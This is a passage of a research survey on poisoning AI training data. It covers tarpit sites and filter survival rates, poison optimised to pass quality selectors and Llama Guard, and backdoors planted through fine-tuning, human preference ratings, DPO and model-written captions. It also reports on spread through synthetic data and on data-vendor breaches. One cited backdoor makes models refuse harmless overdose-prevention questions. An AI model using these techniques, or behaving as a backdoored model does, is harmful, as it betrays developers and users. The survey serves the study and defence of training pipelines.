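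The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 of them by hand. They looked for functions that don't exist, real functions used wrongly, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one of these defects in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. In one example, every command in the program is valid, but the program does the opposite of what it should when a value is missing.

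They then ran the code through the public pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open model for writing programs. The pipeline removes near-copies, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. Of the Poison Fountain code, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Filtering barely changed the share of defective samples, which was 65.2% among those that passed. They did not check the real code by hand, and it presumably has bugs too, so the share of defects that the service adds is unknown. The test also assumes that the code reaches public repositories, because StarCoder2's developers collected code from there and not from web pages.

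The results for text varied much more. The researchers rebuilt the pipelines behind three open datasets and measured how much of each kind of text passed:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
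| Unfiltered crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters removed most of the Poison Fountain text, but they removed an even larger share of real technical documentation. One formatting rule accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain removals, and the same rule removed the real documentation. Few of the unfiltered pages passed, mainly because most were not in English. Of the English pages, 33.2% passed FineWeb's filters and 46.8% passed C4's.

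Formatting mattered just as much for the tarpits. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built their own maze and found that trivial changes to its layout could cut the share of pages surviving one pipeline from nearly all to almost none, while leaving the share surviving another unchanged. A survival rate measured on one pipeline therefore does little to predict the rate on another.

Some of this output has already entered public datasets. In the six Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 distinct documents from three sites known to run such tools. Nepenthes produced 495 of them and Poison Fountain only 14. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer.

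The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a dataset that developers already train on, and found one Nepenthes page. The two snapshots they searched had captured 36 pages from that maze. Their rebuilt pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would survive. The page is nonsense assembled from fragments of real sentences, including one about the Red Sox playing the Dutch, and FineWeb's language detector classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

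The discovery confirms that unwanted text can get from a website into a released dataset without help from anyone inside the pipeline. The researchers did not train any models on the material, and a single page of nonsense is very unlikely to affect a model.

### Poison that a classifier caught

In one experiment, a quality classifier caught everything. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. The owner chooses a secret prompt $x_s$ and a secret response $y_s$, both made of random tokens, and puts neither in the dataset. Instead, the owner searches for a poisoned text $x_p$ that pushes the model's parameters $\theta$ in nearly the same direction during training as the secret pair would:

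$$\max_{x_p}\ \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_s \mid x_s),\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_p)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a text, and each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which training moves the parameters. The cosine is highest when the two directions match.

The method worked on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. In the strongest result, a model trained without the poison would have had about a one in $10^{55}$ chance of matching the secret responses equally well. Scores on standard tests did not noticeably change. The secret does not appear in the training data, so a developer could not find it by searching there.

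But the poison is easy to spot. It reads like scrambled word fragments because the researchers optimised it only for its effect on the model. They ran an off-the-shelf NVIDIA quality classifier over the dataset, and it rated every poisoned sample as low quality, but they did not report how much clean text it would also have rejected. They also suggested filtering by perplexity, but gave no perplexity figure for clean text to compare with the poison's.

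Classifiers can give nonsense a passing score. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that DCLM-Baseline's classifier scored 89.7% of Iocaine's pages above its threshold, even though the pages consist of titles, descriptions and links, with no article. In the full pipeline, none of the pages reached the classifier, because the language detector removed most of them and a simple rule removed the rest.

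### Form, not truth

Filters catch poison that looks unusual, such as the scrambled text in *Winter Soldier*, but they mostly miss poison that is merely false. Comments about cars pass nearly as often as other comments, and faulty code passes nearly as often as working code, because both look normal.

Filters pass poisoned examples from known attacks at about the same rate as clean ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared poisoned examples from three published attacks with their clean originals, and the share that passed differed by at most 6.4 percentage points in any test. In one of these attacks, the poison replaces a model's refusals with harmful answers. A standard set of filtering rules passed the poisoned versions slightly more often than the originals, because refusals are short and the harmful answers are longer and fluent.

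This is a poor match for what harms large models. Mohri and colleagues added random strings and documents with shuffled words to a small sample of Common Crawl. Small models got worse, but the damage shrank in larger models trained for long enough, and the shuffled text helped them. The researchers expect more harm from false statements in otherwise normal text, such as many documents naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. They did not test deliberate poison. Gibberish can still be dangerous when it always follows a trigger, as in the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted.

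Their results also give developers a reason to filter less. With enough computing power, their models did best on the unfiltered sample. They estimate that the same would hold for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens at about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Filtering still helps below that scale, but the best filter is likely to become looser as computing power grows, which would let more poison through.

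Scoring documents for accuracy, as the developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash did, addresses the problem more directly but is hard to do well. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects in the 322 Poison Fountain samples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the human checkers agreed with one another at 0.92. Three models got the overall share of defective samples about right but flagged different samples than the humans did. The models did worst on broken logic and misused functions, which a reader can find only by following the whole document. Stronger models would probably do better, but even a perfect fact-checker would have little basis for rejecting an opinion, such as a comment that calls a Citroën more comfortable than a Renault.

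## Can poison be written so that quality selection keeps it?

Quality-based selection is much stricter than ordinary web filters and often keeps a tenth of the data or less. This can remove most of the poison, but it also gives the attacker a score to aim for. If the poison scores well, a strict selector keeps it while discarding clean data, so poison makes up a larger share of the training set than before.

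### How selectors score text

An attacker can satisfy the simple rules by writing normal prose, so the scoring model is the main obstacle. For large text collections it is usually a small classifier, because running a large language model over billions of pages would cost too much. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the developers trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. They then ran the small model over 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

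*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes an even simpler classifier, used to build DCLM-Baseline, that scores a page by the words it contains. The cut-off is a percentile, so a page must outscore most others in its collection and could pass in one collection but fail in another.

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a language model to score every example directly. The model reads the instruction and the answer and rates the pair, for instance for accuracy or overall quality.

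### When selection raises the share of poison

In the formula for the share of poison after selection, the denominator is simply the fraction of the whole dataset that remains. Calling that fraction $\kappa$ gives

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\, r_P}{\kappa},$$

where $\rho$ is the share before selection and $r_P$ is the fraction of the poison that selection keeps. The share rises whenever $r_P$ is larger than $\kappa$, even if the selector removes most of the poison. A selector that keeps a tenth of the data can raise the share up to tenfold.

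In an early test, quality selection worked against some poisoning attacks but not others, although none of the poison had been written to pass a selector. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, poisoned 1% of a set of 52,002 instructions and answers. Six of their attacks slanted a model's answers for or against Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion, and a seventh inserted a line of code into Python programs. As a defence, they had ChatGPT rate every example for accuracy and kept about the top-rated 18%.

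The share of poison fell in six of the seven attacks, in one case to 0.03%, or about three examples. It rose to 1.14% in the seventh, which used praise of Biden, because the filter removed a smaller fraction of the pro-Biden examples (about 80%, calculated from the formula) than of the clean ones (82%).

Filtering worked least well against praise of Biden and both slants on abortion, which also had the most poison left afterwards. These three slants did the least damage to answer quality. GPT-4 rated the poisoned models' answers on those topics between 6.4 and 6.7 out of 10, compared with 4.4 to 6.0 for the other three slants. Filtering by ChatGPT's ratings therefore seems to have caught a slant mainly when it made the answer worse.

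### Rewriting harmful examples to score well

Li and colleagues tested poison written to score well on quality ratings and weaken a chat model's safety training. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a collection of questions and answers written by people. DataMan, a language model trained to rate text quality, scored the examples, and they discarded the lowest-scoring 10% to 90%, depending on the run. They fine-tuned three open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the remainder and gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

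The table gives the range over the three models. Before any fine-tuning they scored between 1.13 and 1.69.

| Poison | Kept when selection discards 10% | Kept when it discards 90% | Harmfulness without selection | Harmfulness after discarding 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.20–2.74 | 1.65–1.73 |
| Openly harmful examples | 30% | 0% | 4.36–4.64 | 1.69–1.87 |
| Ordinary examples chosen for their harmful effect | 58–98% | 12–39% | 2.35–3.03 | 1.67–2.05 |
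| Optimised, starting from ordinary examples | 97–100% | 83–85% | 2.23–3.05 | 1.63–2.36 |
| Optimised, starting from harmful examples | 100% | 91–92% | 2.55–3.94 | 3.30–4.01 |

Selection worked well against openly harmful examples. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of the data removed 70% of them, and the strictest setting removed them all, leaving models about as safe as those trained on clean data. Ordinary-looking poison was harder to remove because its scores overlap with those of clean data. Only strict selection removed most of it, and that also discarded most of the clean data.

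A language model creates the optimised poison by repeatedly rewriting each example in a two-stage search. The first stage looks for versions that would push the target model's parameters in nearly the same direction as openly harmful examples would. The second continues the search but penalises versions with a low quality score. Bouaziz and colleagues used a similar measure of influence for *Winter Soldier*, but their method produced word fragments that a classifier easily caught. The optimised poison reads like ordinary prose because a language model writes it. One finished example is about humane ways to discipline a pet.

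Many developers also screen training data for harmful content, but this would not have helped much either. Llama Guard, a model built for such screening, flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful examples but only 7 of the 100 examples optimised from harmful ones.

Poison made up 5% of the data before selection. If the strictest setting kept 200 examples and 91 of them were poisoned, the share afterwards was

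$$\rho' = \frac{0.05 \times 0.91}{0.10} = 45.5\%.$$

Selection made the attack stronger on one of the three models, Llama2-7B-Chat, raising its harmfulness from 2.55 to 3.30. The other two models barely changed. But the same selection made models trained only on clean data safer, so the gap between poisoned and clean models widened for all three.

Poison could survive selection and still have little effect. More than four-fifths of the poison that started from ordinary examples survived the strictest setting, but it made two of the models only slightly more harmful than clean data did, and the third no more harmful.

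Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much poison a selector keeps. Suppose the attacker makes poison by rewriting ordinary examples, and no rewrite changes an example's score by more than $\delta$. Let $r_D$ be the fraction of the clean data that selection keeps. Then at any threshold $\tau$,

$$r_P(\tau) \ge r_D(\tau + \delta).$$

The theorem guarantees that the selector keeps at least as large a fraction of the poison as it would keep of the clean data if the threshold were $\delta$ higher. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and the guarantee is weak unless $\delta$ is small. On a five-point scale with a threshold of 5, the guaranteed fraction is zero if scores can change by one point. The theorem also doesn't cover the most damaging poison, which started from harmful examples. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

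### What the attack depends on

In the main experiments, the attacker optimised the poison with the same scorer that the developer used for selection. Few attackers would have that scorer, but they may not need it. When Li and colleagues left out the second stage, in which the poison is optimised against the scorer, 88% of the poison still received one of the two highest ratings, and harmfulness after strict selection was 3.21 instead of 3.30. Competent rewriting by a language model seems to be almost enough to get a good score.

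The poison also worked against selectors it was not optimised for. Li and colleagues tested QuRater and DEITA, and at the strictest setting both kept far more of the optimised examples than of the other kinds of poison. The models trained on the selected data were still harmful.

Other evidence suggests that transfer is harder. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the style of a text can raise a language-model judge's rating by one or two points on a nine-point scale, but that text tuned to one judge often fails to raise another's rating. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues began with good answers and so had to exploit each judge's quirks, whereas Li and colleagues began with harmful examples that had plenty of room for general improvement.

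The first stage needs access to a model's internals, which only open models provide, but it doesn't have to be the victim's model. After strict selection, poison optimised on Llama2-7B-Chat gave harmfulness scores between 2.85 and 4.05 on four other open models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues did not test a closed commercial model.

Scale is the weakest part of the case. A set of 2,000 examples is small compared with the public fine-tuning sets that Liang and colleagues examined, which had at least 160,800. A hundred poisoned examples would make up 0.06% of a set of 160,800. Selection as strict and as favourable to the attacker as in this experiment would raise that share to about 0.6%. An attacker would need about 8,000 poisoned examples to start at 5%. Li and colleagues varied the clean data only between 900 and 2,900 examples, and found that adding more reduced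 the harm at first but then made little difference.

Whether the poison is kept also depends on the quality of the clean data, because a selector that keeps the top tenth ranks the poison against everything else in the set. Dolly's answers are often short and plain, so the same poison might rank lower in a collection that had already passed a strict selection.

Image classifiers have a similar weakness when their training data is selected for something other than quality. In active learning, people label the pictures a model is least certain about. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, altered pictures so that they carried a hidden trigger and left the model uncertain. With at most 1% of the pool poisoned, the backdoor worked up to 94% of the time, a 43% improvement over random selection. The labels were all correct, so checking them would not have exposed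 the attack. But the attack relies on the strong assumption that the attacker has full access to the current model.

### The effect of an encyclopedia style

The size of pretraining data makes this kind of optimisation difficult, but the classifiers that select the data are simpler. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping every fact and adding none. They then scored the original and rewritten pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two NVIDIA classifiers.

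All three classifiers scored the rewritten pages higher on average. FineWeb-Edu's mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two means rose slightly more. At the usual threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The score for one customer's account of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, although the rewritten page was no more educational than the original.

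A few per cent is a large increase when so few pages pass in the first place. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of its source tokens. If about 9% of pages pass as written and another 6% pass after rewriting, style alone raises an average page's chance of passing by about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because it assumes the share of pages kept equals the share of tokens kept, and it ignores pages whose scores fall after rewriting.

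Some of the bias comes from the language model whose ratings the classifier was trained to imitate. Three people rated each of 100 pages using the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. That gap is probably larger than usual, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

The study did not involve planting poison or training a language model on the results, so it shows a way past the classifier but not a complete attack. The method would suit an attacker who controls whole pages. Someone posting comments cannot restyle the article above them, which may be why Graf and colleagues saw no significant gain from revising their comments in response to the filters' scores.

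### Leaked exam questions

Quality selection can also concentrate unwanted text that nobody wrote to pass it. Copies of the standard test questions used to compare language models leak onto the web, and a model trained on them may get an inflated score. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested how quality classifiers treat such leaks. They hid 35 test questions with their answers among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers.

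For two of the three tests, MMLU (school and university subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the DCLM classifier put every question in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5%, $r_P = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, so the share of leaked questions rises twentyfold. Repeating the best-rated pages, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, would increase that share further.

The classifier probably ranked the exam questions highly because a question with a worked solution resembles the text it learned to favour. Like the Olmo 3 classifier, it was trained on chatbot-style answers and simple explanations from a forum. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the questions highly. Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier on broader ratings of accuracy, clarity and usefulness, and it did not noticeably favour the questions. Poison written as a question and answer might benefit from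 the same preference, though the researchers did not test this.

Real training data shows signs of this concentration. Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 1% of MMLU's questions in the training data of the first OLMo model and 24% in that of OLMo 2, which used data selected by the DCLM classifier. The two datasets differ in other ways, and some matches are false positives, because a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" appears in many places.

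A developer who switches to a classifier without this preference gives up some performance. In the comparison, the classifiers that help models learn most from a given amount of data also ranked the test questions highest. Godey and colleagues selected for good writing instead, and their models wrote well but scored poorly on standard tests, so a developer competing on those tests has little reason to do the same.

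## What changes when the attacker writes, labels or rates the data?

Besides collecting training data from the web, developers pay people to write example answers, ask users which of two answers they prefer, and download datasets that volunteers have put together. To poison such data, attackers have to get hired or persuade a developer to use a dataset they uploaded, but after that they face few filters.

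Each example also affects the model more, because these datasets are small and developers train on them repeatedly. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained for ten passes over a set of about 5,000 examples, in which 100 poisoned examples made up 2% of the data. Developers also reuse good datasets. Google, for instance, combined more than a thousand open ones to train FLAN-PaLM.

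### Writing the examples

Wan and colleagues tried to make language models judge any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They put poisoned examples into five of ten small datasets about sentiment and abusive language, then tested the models on thirteen similar tasks absent from the training data. With 100 falsely labelled examples, such as insults marked as praise, the model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts containing the name.

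The model still misjudged 55.6% with 100 correctly labelled examples, and 77.6% with 400. Checking or replacing the labels would not stop this attack. The researchers searched for texts that were truly positive, repeated the name and looked negative to a model. One was a review that called the characters bland but credited James Bond with saving the film. To classify such an example correctly, the model has to learn that the name itself indicates a positive text.

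The goal of a second attack was to degrade the model's output on any task whenever the trigger appeared. The number of tasks poisoned mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. With 756 poisoned examples in two training tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost on the same altered inputs. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who can poison a few examples in each of many contributed datasets may therefore do more damage than one who controls a single dataset.

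These were older models, but the number of examples has held up well, since Souly and colleagues needed even fewer for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Making a dataset worth downloading

Anyone can upload a dataset, and an attacker can give developers a reason to choose a poisoned one by making it raise a model's score on a standard test. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built such datasets in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They fine-tuned two open models of 3 and 4 billion parameters for three tasks, using data that was 2% to 10% poison. When the attacker controlled only the training data, scores on the clean test rose by 2 to 37 points and the backdoors worked at least 91.7% of the time. One backdoor, triggered by the subject of the question, made the models refuse harmless questions about preventing overdoses or self-harm.

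The poison itself probably did not raise the scores, since it teaches wrong answers. For two of the three tasks, Wu, Hong and colleagues compared the poisoned models with models that had no extra training, so a clean version of the same dataset might have helped just as much. The attacker would still have to build a dataset good enough to compete with clean ones. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not measure whether developers would adopt the data.

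They also tried poisoning the test instead of the training data. This attack works if a developer cheats by training on the test questions, or on new questions that a language model derives from them. Even after such rewriting and a filter that removed close copies of the test, the backdoors worked at least 90.3% of the time. The triggers in these experiments were a topic or a way of formatting the answer options. Both survived paraphrasing almost every time, while rare strings of characters vanished completely, much as they did when Graf and colleagues had web pages rewritten.

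### Rating answers

Many chatbots learn from preference data. A person writes a prompt, reads two answers from a model and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater can write the prompts and choose which answers to mark as better, but can't write the answers.

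In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested an attack in which a malicious rater adds a secret word to harmful prompts and always prefers the more harmful answer. The attacker wants the word to become a universal backdoor, so that the finished chatbot complies with any harmful request containing it. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by changing part of a public dataset of about 42,500 rated conversations.

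The reward model normally scored the safer answer higher 73% of the time. With only 212 poisoned conversations, or 0.5% of the data, this fell to 42.5% for prompts containing the secret word, while accuracy on other prompts did not fall.

The chatbot was much harder to poison. The universal backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the conversations (more than 2,100) were poisoned, and this rate was about the same for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 3% was enough when the backdoor was limited to one subject, murder, or when the reinforcement learning ran twice as long. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to work with ratings from honest people, who often disagree.

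The researchers say the attack may be impractical because one rater is unlikely to supply 5% of a large dataset. But the 5% figure comes from a single public dataset, and they assumed that nobody checks the ratings. A filter for harmful content would not help, because developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to teach a model to refuse them.

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). This seems to make poisoning easier. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a backdoor to work on 92.8% of triggered requests with 1.5% of the pairs poisoned, and on all of them with 2%. However, Wu, Hong and colleagues never got above 30% with DPO, because their models learned the poisoned preferences but only partly reflected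 them in their answers.

### Poisoning both stages

Developers usually train chatbots on example answers, then on preferences. Sanderson and colleagues studied an attacker who can tamper with both datasets. Their dataset of example answers had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, about 90 examples, was enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Training on clean preferences then reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, whether the training used DPO or a reward model.

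The backdoor was still present but dormant. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 100% after DPO, while poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone gave 0%. The researchers describe 0.5% plus 1% as the same budget as 1.5% of the preference pairs, but the two datasets differ in size. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 conversations in Rando and Tramèr's dataset, the split attack took about 450 poisoned examples and the attack on preferences alone about 640, so splitting the poison took fewer poisoned examples than their comparison suggests.

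With a reward model, the attack needed both stages. Poisoned preferences alone had almost no effect, even at 5%, but they revived a backdoor from the first stage in models of 4 billion parameters or more. This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's result at the same rate, possibly because their main experiments also used the poisoned conversations in the earlier fine-tuning. However, they write that the attack works without this.

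The attacker has to use the same trigger in both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, the first attacker's trigger had little or no effect on the finished model. So the threat comes from someone who can reach both datasets, such as a company that supplies both. Some newer training methods score answers by fixed rules and use no preference data, so a dishonest rater has no data to poison.

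### When users choose what the next model learns

Some image generators show each user several pictures and train the next version on the ones people pick. A competitor could pay people to pick badly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyzes how this affects the model over many rounds of retraining.

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model produces picture $x$ in round $t$. Let $u(x)$ measure how much genuine users like the picture, $v(x)$ how strongly malicious users favour it, and $\phi$ the malicious share of users. If people choose from many pictures at once, and the next model trains only on their choices, then

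$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{u(x)}{\mathbb{E}_t[u]} + \phi\,\frac{v(x)}{\mathbb{E}_t[v]}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the current model's output. A picture becomes more common if users like it more than the average picture. Averaging $u$ over the new model's output gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[u] = \mathbb{E}_t[u] + (1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(u)}{\mathbb{E}_t[u]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(u,v)}{\mathbb{E}_t[v]}.$$

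The variance term comes from genuine users and is never negative, so without an attack the model keeps moving towards what they like. The covariance term is close to zero if malicious users' choices are unrelated to genuine users' preferences, so random clicking only slows the improvement. The covariance term is negative if malicious users favour what genuine users dislike. If it outweighs the variance term, each new model pleases genuine users less than the last.

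Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They simulated users with a simple rule that ranked aeroplanes first, then cars, and so on down the list. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on the 25,000 that a reward model selected. With honest preferences, the image model produced more and more aeroplanes. When the attacker reversed a carefully chosen 20% of the preferences, the image model produced mostly the least popular categories, such as horses and ships. Reversing a random 20% did much less damage, though the results varied between runs.

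Adding real photographs to each round is a common way to stop a model from degrading when it trains on its own output. Here it helped only partly. The mix of categories moved back towards that of the real photographs, but not towards aeroplanes, because the photographs contain no information about what users prefer. Removing unusual choices may also exclude the choices of genuine users with minority tastes.

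This is a small simulation with a powerful attacker, who has a good estimate of what the rival's users like and controls a fifth of the comparisons. It would be hard to control that share on a service with millions of users, but it might not be on a new one with few ratings.

### Captions written by models

The labeller may also be a model. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed thirteen image generators. Three had no documentation on their training data. Of the other ten, all eight released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 were trained on captions written by a vision-language model, which describes pictures in words. Six of the eight used publicly available captioning models.

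Automatic captions defeat the simplest attack, in which someone publishes a picture of a statue with the caption "cat", because the captioning model replaces that caption with a correct one. But an attacker can also alter the picture so that the model writes a false caption. The researchers gave pictures of statues the same kind of slight alteration that Shan and colleagues used in Nightshade, but aimed it at the captioning model. The model then described a cat, and a generator trained on the pictures and their new captions drew statues when asked for cats. This gives the attacker some control over captions, which the domain buyers in Carlini and colleagues' study did not have.

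The altered pictures fooled three open captioning models between 71% and 93% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Commercial systems were harder to fool because the attacker can't inspect their internals. An attack tuned to one captioning model almost never worked on another, so the researchers tuned their pictures to eight image-recognition models at once. Microsoft's system then mislabelled 42% of the pictures and Google's 45%. An attacker can check each picture against these systems for a fraction of a cent and publish only those that work.

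The researchers next fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on data that included mislabelled pictures. With 25 mislabelled pictures for each targeted word, it failed to draw the right thing 58% of the time, and with 125 it failed 95% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean model. The researchers targeted 25 words at once in a set of only 12,500 pictures, so using 125 per word meant poisoning a quarter of the data. They also trained an older generator from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, of which 2.5% were poisoned, or 500 per targeted word, and it failed 97% of the time.

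Compressing pictures before captioning them stopped the basic attack completely, but an attacker who expected the compression and adjusted the pictures still got 89% of them mislabelled. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) exploited another weakness in captioning models, making them write a caption of the attacker's choice in 94% to 96% of cases by changing about 1.2% of the picture.

### Stolen data and altered data

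Attackers have already broken into companies that hold training data. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to write training data and judge models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers. Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company. Meta had not returned by July, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

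Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, had two breaches in October 2026. In the second, intruders gained access to datasets and other AI-related data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

These are reports of stolen or exposed data, and none describes a change to training data. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes the closest case, in which an attacker went from reading data to changing software that developers install. The attacker used a key that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given to Fireworks. The key opened a store of records from coding agents, and passwords or similar credentials in those records led to a tampered extension in Cursor's software marketplace.

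Poisoning through a data vendor remains unconfirmed in these cases. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because customers could easily miss a few hundred altered ratings among tens of thousands, even though they notice when their data turns up for sale. The breaches also involved private companies, so they offer no evidence about the public sites that host community datasets.

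## Does poison spread when a poisoned model writes the next dataset?

A model trained on poisoned data may later write training data for other models. With ordinary attacks, very little of the poison carries over.

Liang and colleagues tested this by poisoning 2% of a small fine-tuning set for Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Some attacks planted a hostile opinion of Donald Trump, a false value for the mathematical constant *e*, or praise of OpenAI as the best technology company. Others planted backdoors. The researchers then gave the poisoned model ordinary prompts and measured the infection rate, the share of its answers that contained the planted content.

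They summarise the infection rate as below 0.1%, but their detailed results include rates of up to 0.45% for backdoors and 1.10% for the false constant, which are still low. The backdoors had success rates above 84% on the poisoned model itself in 13 of 15 tests, so weak backdoors can't explain why so little poison spread. The praise of OpenAI is a less useful test, because it barely changed even the poisoned model's own recommendations.

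### Why so little gets through

The infection rate depends on what the second developer asks. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that call up the planted content, either because they concern the chosen topic or because they contain the trigger. Let $a$ be the chance that the answer to such a prompt contains the content, and $b$ the chance for any other prompt. Then

$$\text{infection rate} = \pi a + (1-\pi)\,b.$$

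In an ordinary attack $b$ is close to zero, because the attacker wants the model to behave normally the rest of the time. The infection rate is then about $\pi a$, which can't be higher than $\pi$.

Liang and colleagues measured $\pi$ in public collections of prompts. In a general-purpose set of 939,343 prompts, 0.09% touched on one of the poisoned topics and 0.24% on another. The share was 0.23% in a set for safety training and rounded to zero in a set of 3.2 million prompts.

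Poisoning the first model more heavily helps little, because it can only raise $a$, which can't exceed 1, and the attacker has no influence over $\pi$. If $\pi$ is 0.24% and the poisoned model already produces the content for 90% of the relevant prompts, the infection rate is about 0.22%, and perfect success would raise it only to 0.24%. Liang and colleagues argue that even a poisoning rate of 40% would make no difference. Their argument holds only while $b$ stays near zero, which it probably didn't for the false constant. The infection rate for that error was 1.10%, well above any of the measured shares, so it must have appeared in answers to other questions too.

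The next model can be unsafe even when the infection rate is low. In the set of 939,343 prompts, 0.24% is about 2,250 prompts. If the poisoned model slanted nearly all of its answers to those prompts, the next model would learn about the topic almost entirely from slanted examples. Liang and colleagues used sets of only 4,000 or 5,000 examples, where 0.24% is at most 12. In their experiments, ordinary attacks became much less successful in the next model, but that may not hold for a large dataset.

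Planted claims spread more easily when a model rewrites web pages, as in the paraphrasing test by Graf and colleagues, because the developer gives the model the attacker's text directly.

### Planting content in ordinary answers

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that raises $b$. The attacker inserts the planted sentence into ordinary answers in the first model's training data, right after a common phrase, instead of adding separate poisoned examples. The model learns to continue that phrase with the planted sentence. If a share $s$ of ordinary answers contain the phrase, and the planted sentence follows it with probability $c$, then $b$ is roughly $s \times c$. Neither $s$ nor $c$ depends much on the topic of the prompt. The best phrases are frequent and have many possible continuations, so the model doesn't already strongly favor one of them.

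The poisoning rate was still 2%, but the best version of the attack raised the infection rate to between 62% and 88% for the three planted claims. Inserting the sentence at a random point in each answer gave 40% to 67%, so much of the gain came from putting it inside ordinary answers. Placing it at the start gave 1.3% or less.

These rates are surprisingly high. Only 2% of the training answers contained the planted sentence, so a model that matched its training data would include it in about 2% of its own answers. The researchers' derivation explains which phrases suit the attack, but not why the rate rises at least thirtyfold. Other teams would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

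The attack can also spread a backdoor by planting a sentence that describes how to respond when the trigger appears. Between 22% and 67% of the synthetic answers then contained this description. But the backdoor often became weaker in the first model, and in one case its success rate fell from 99.5% to 56.6%. Using half of the poison in the ordinary way and half inside normal answers mostly fixed this. Success rates in the first model were then at least 69.5%, and infection rates were 25% to 79%.

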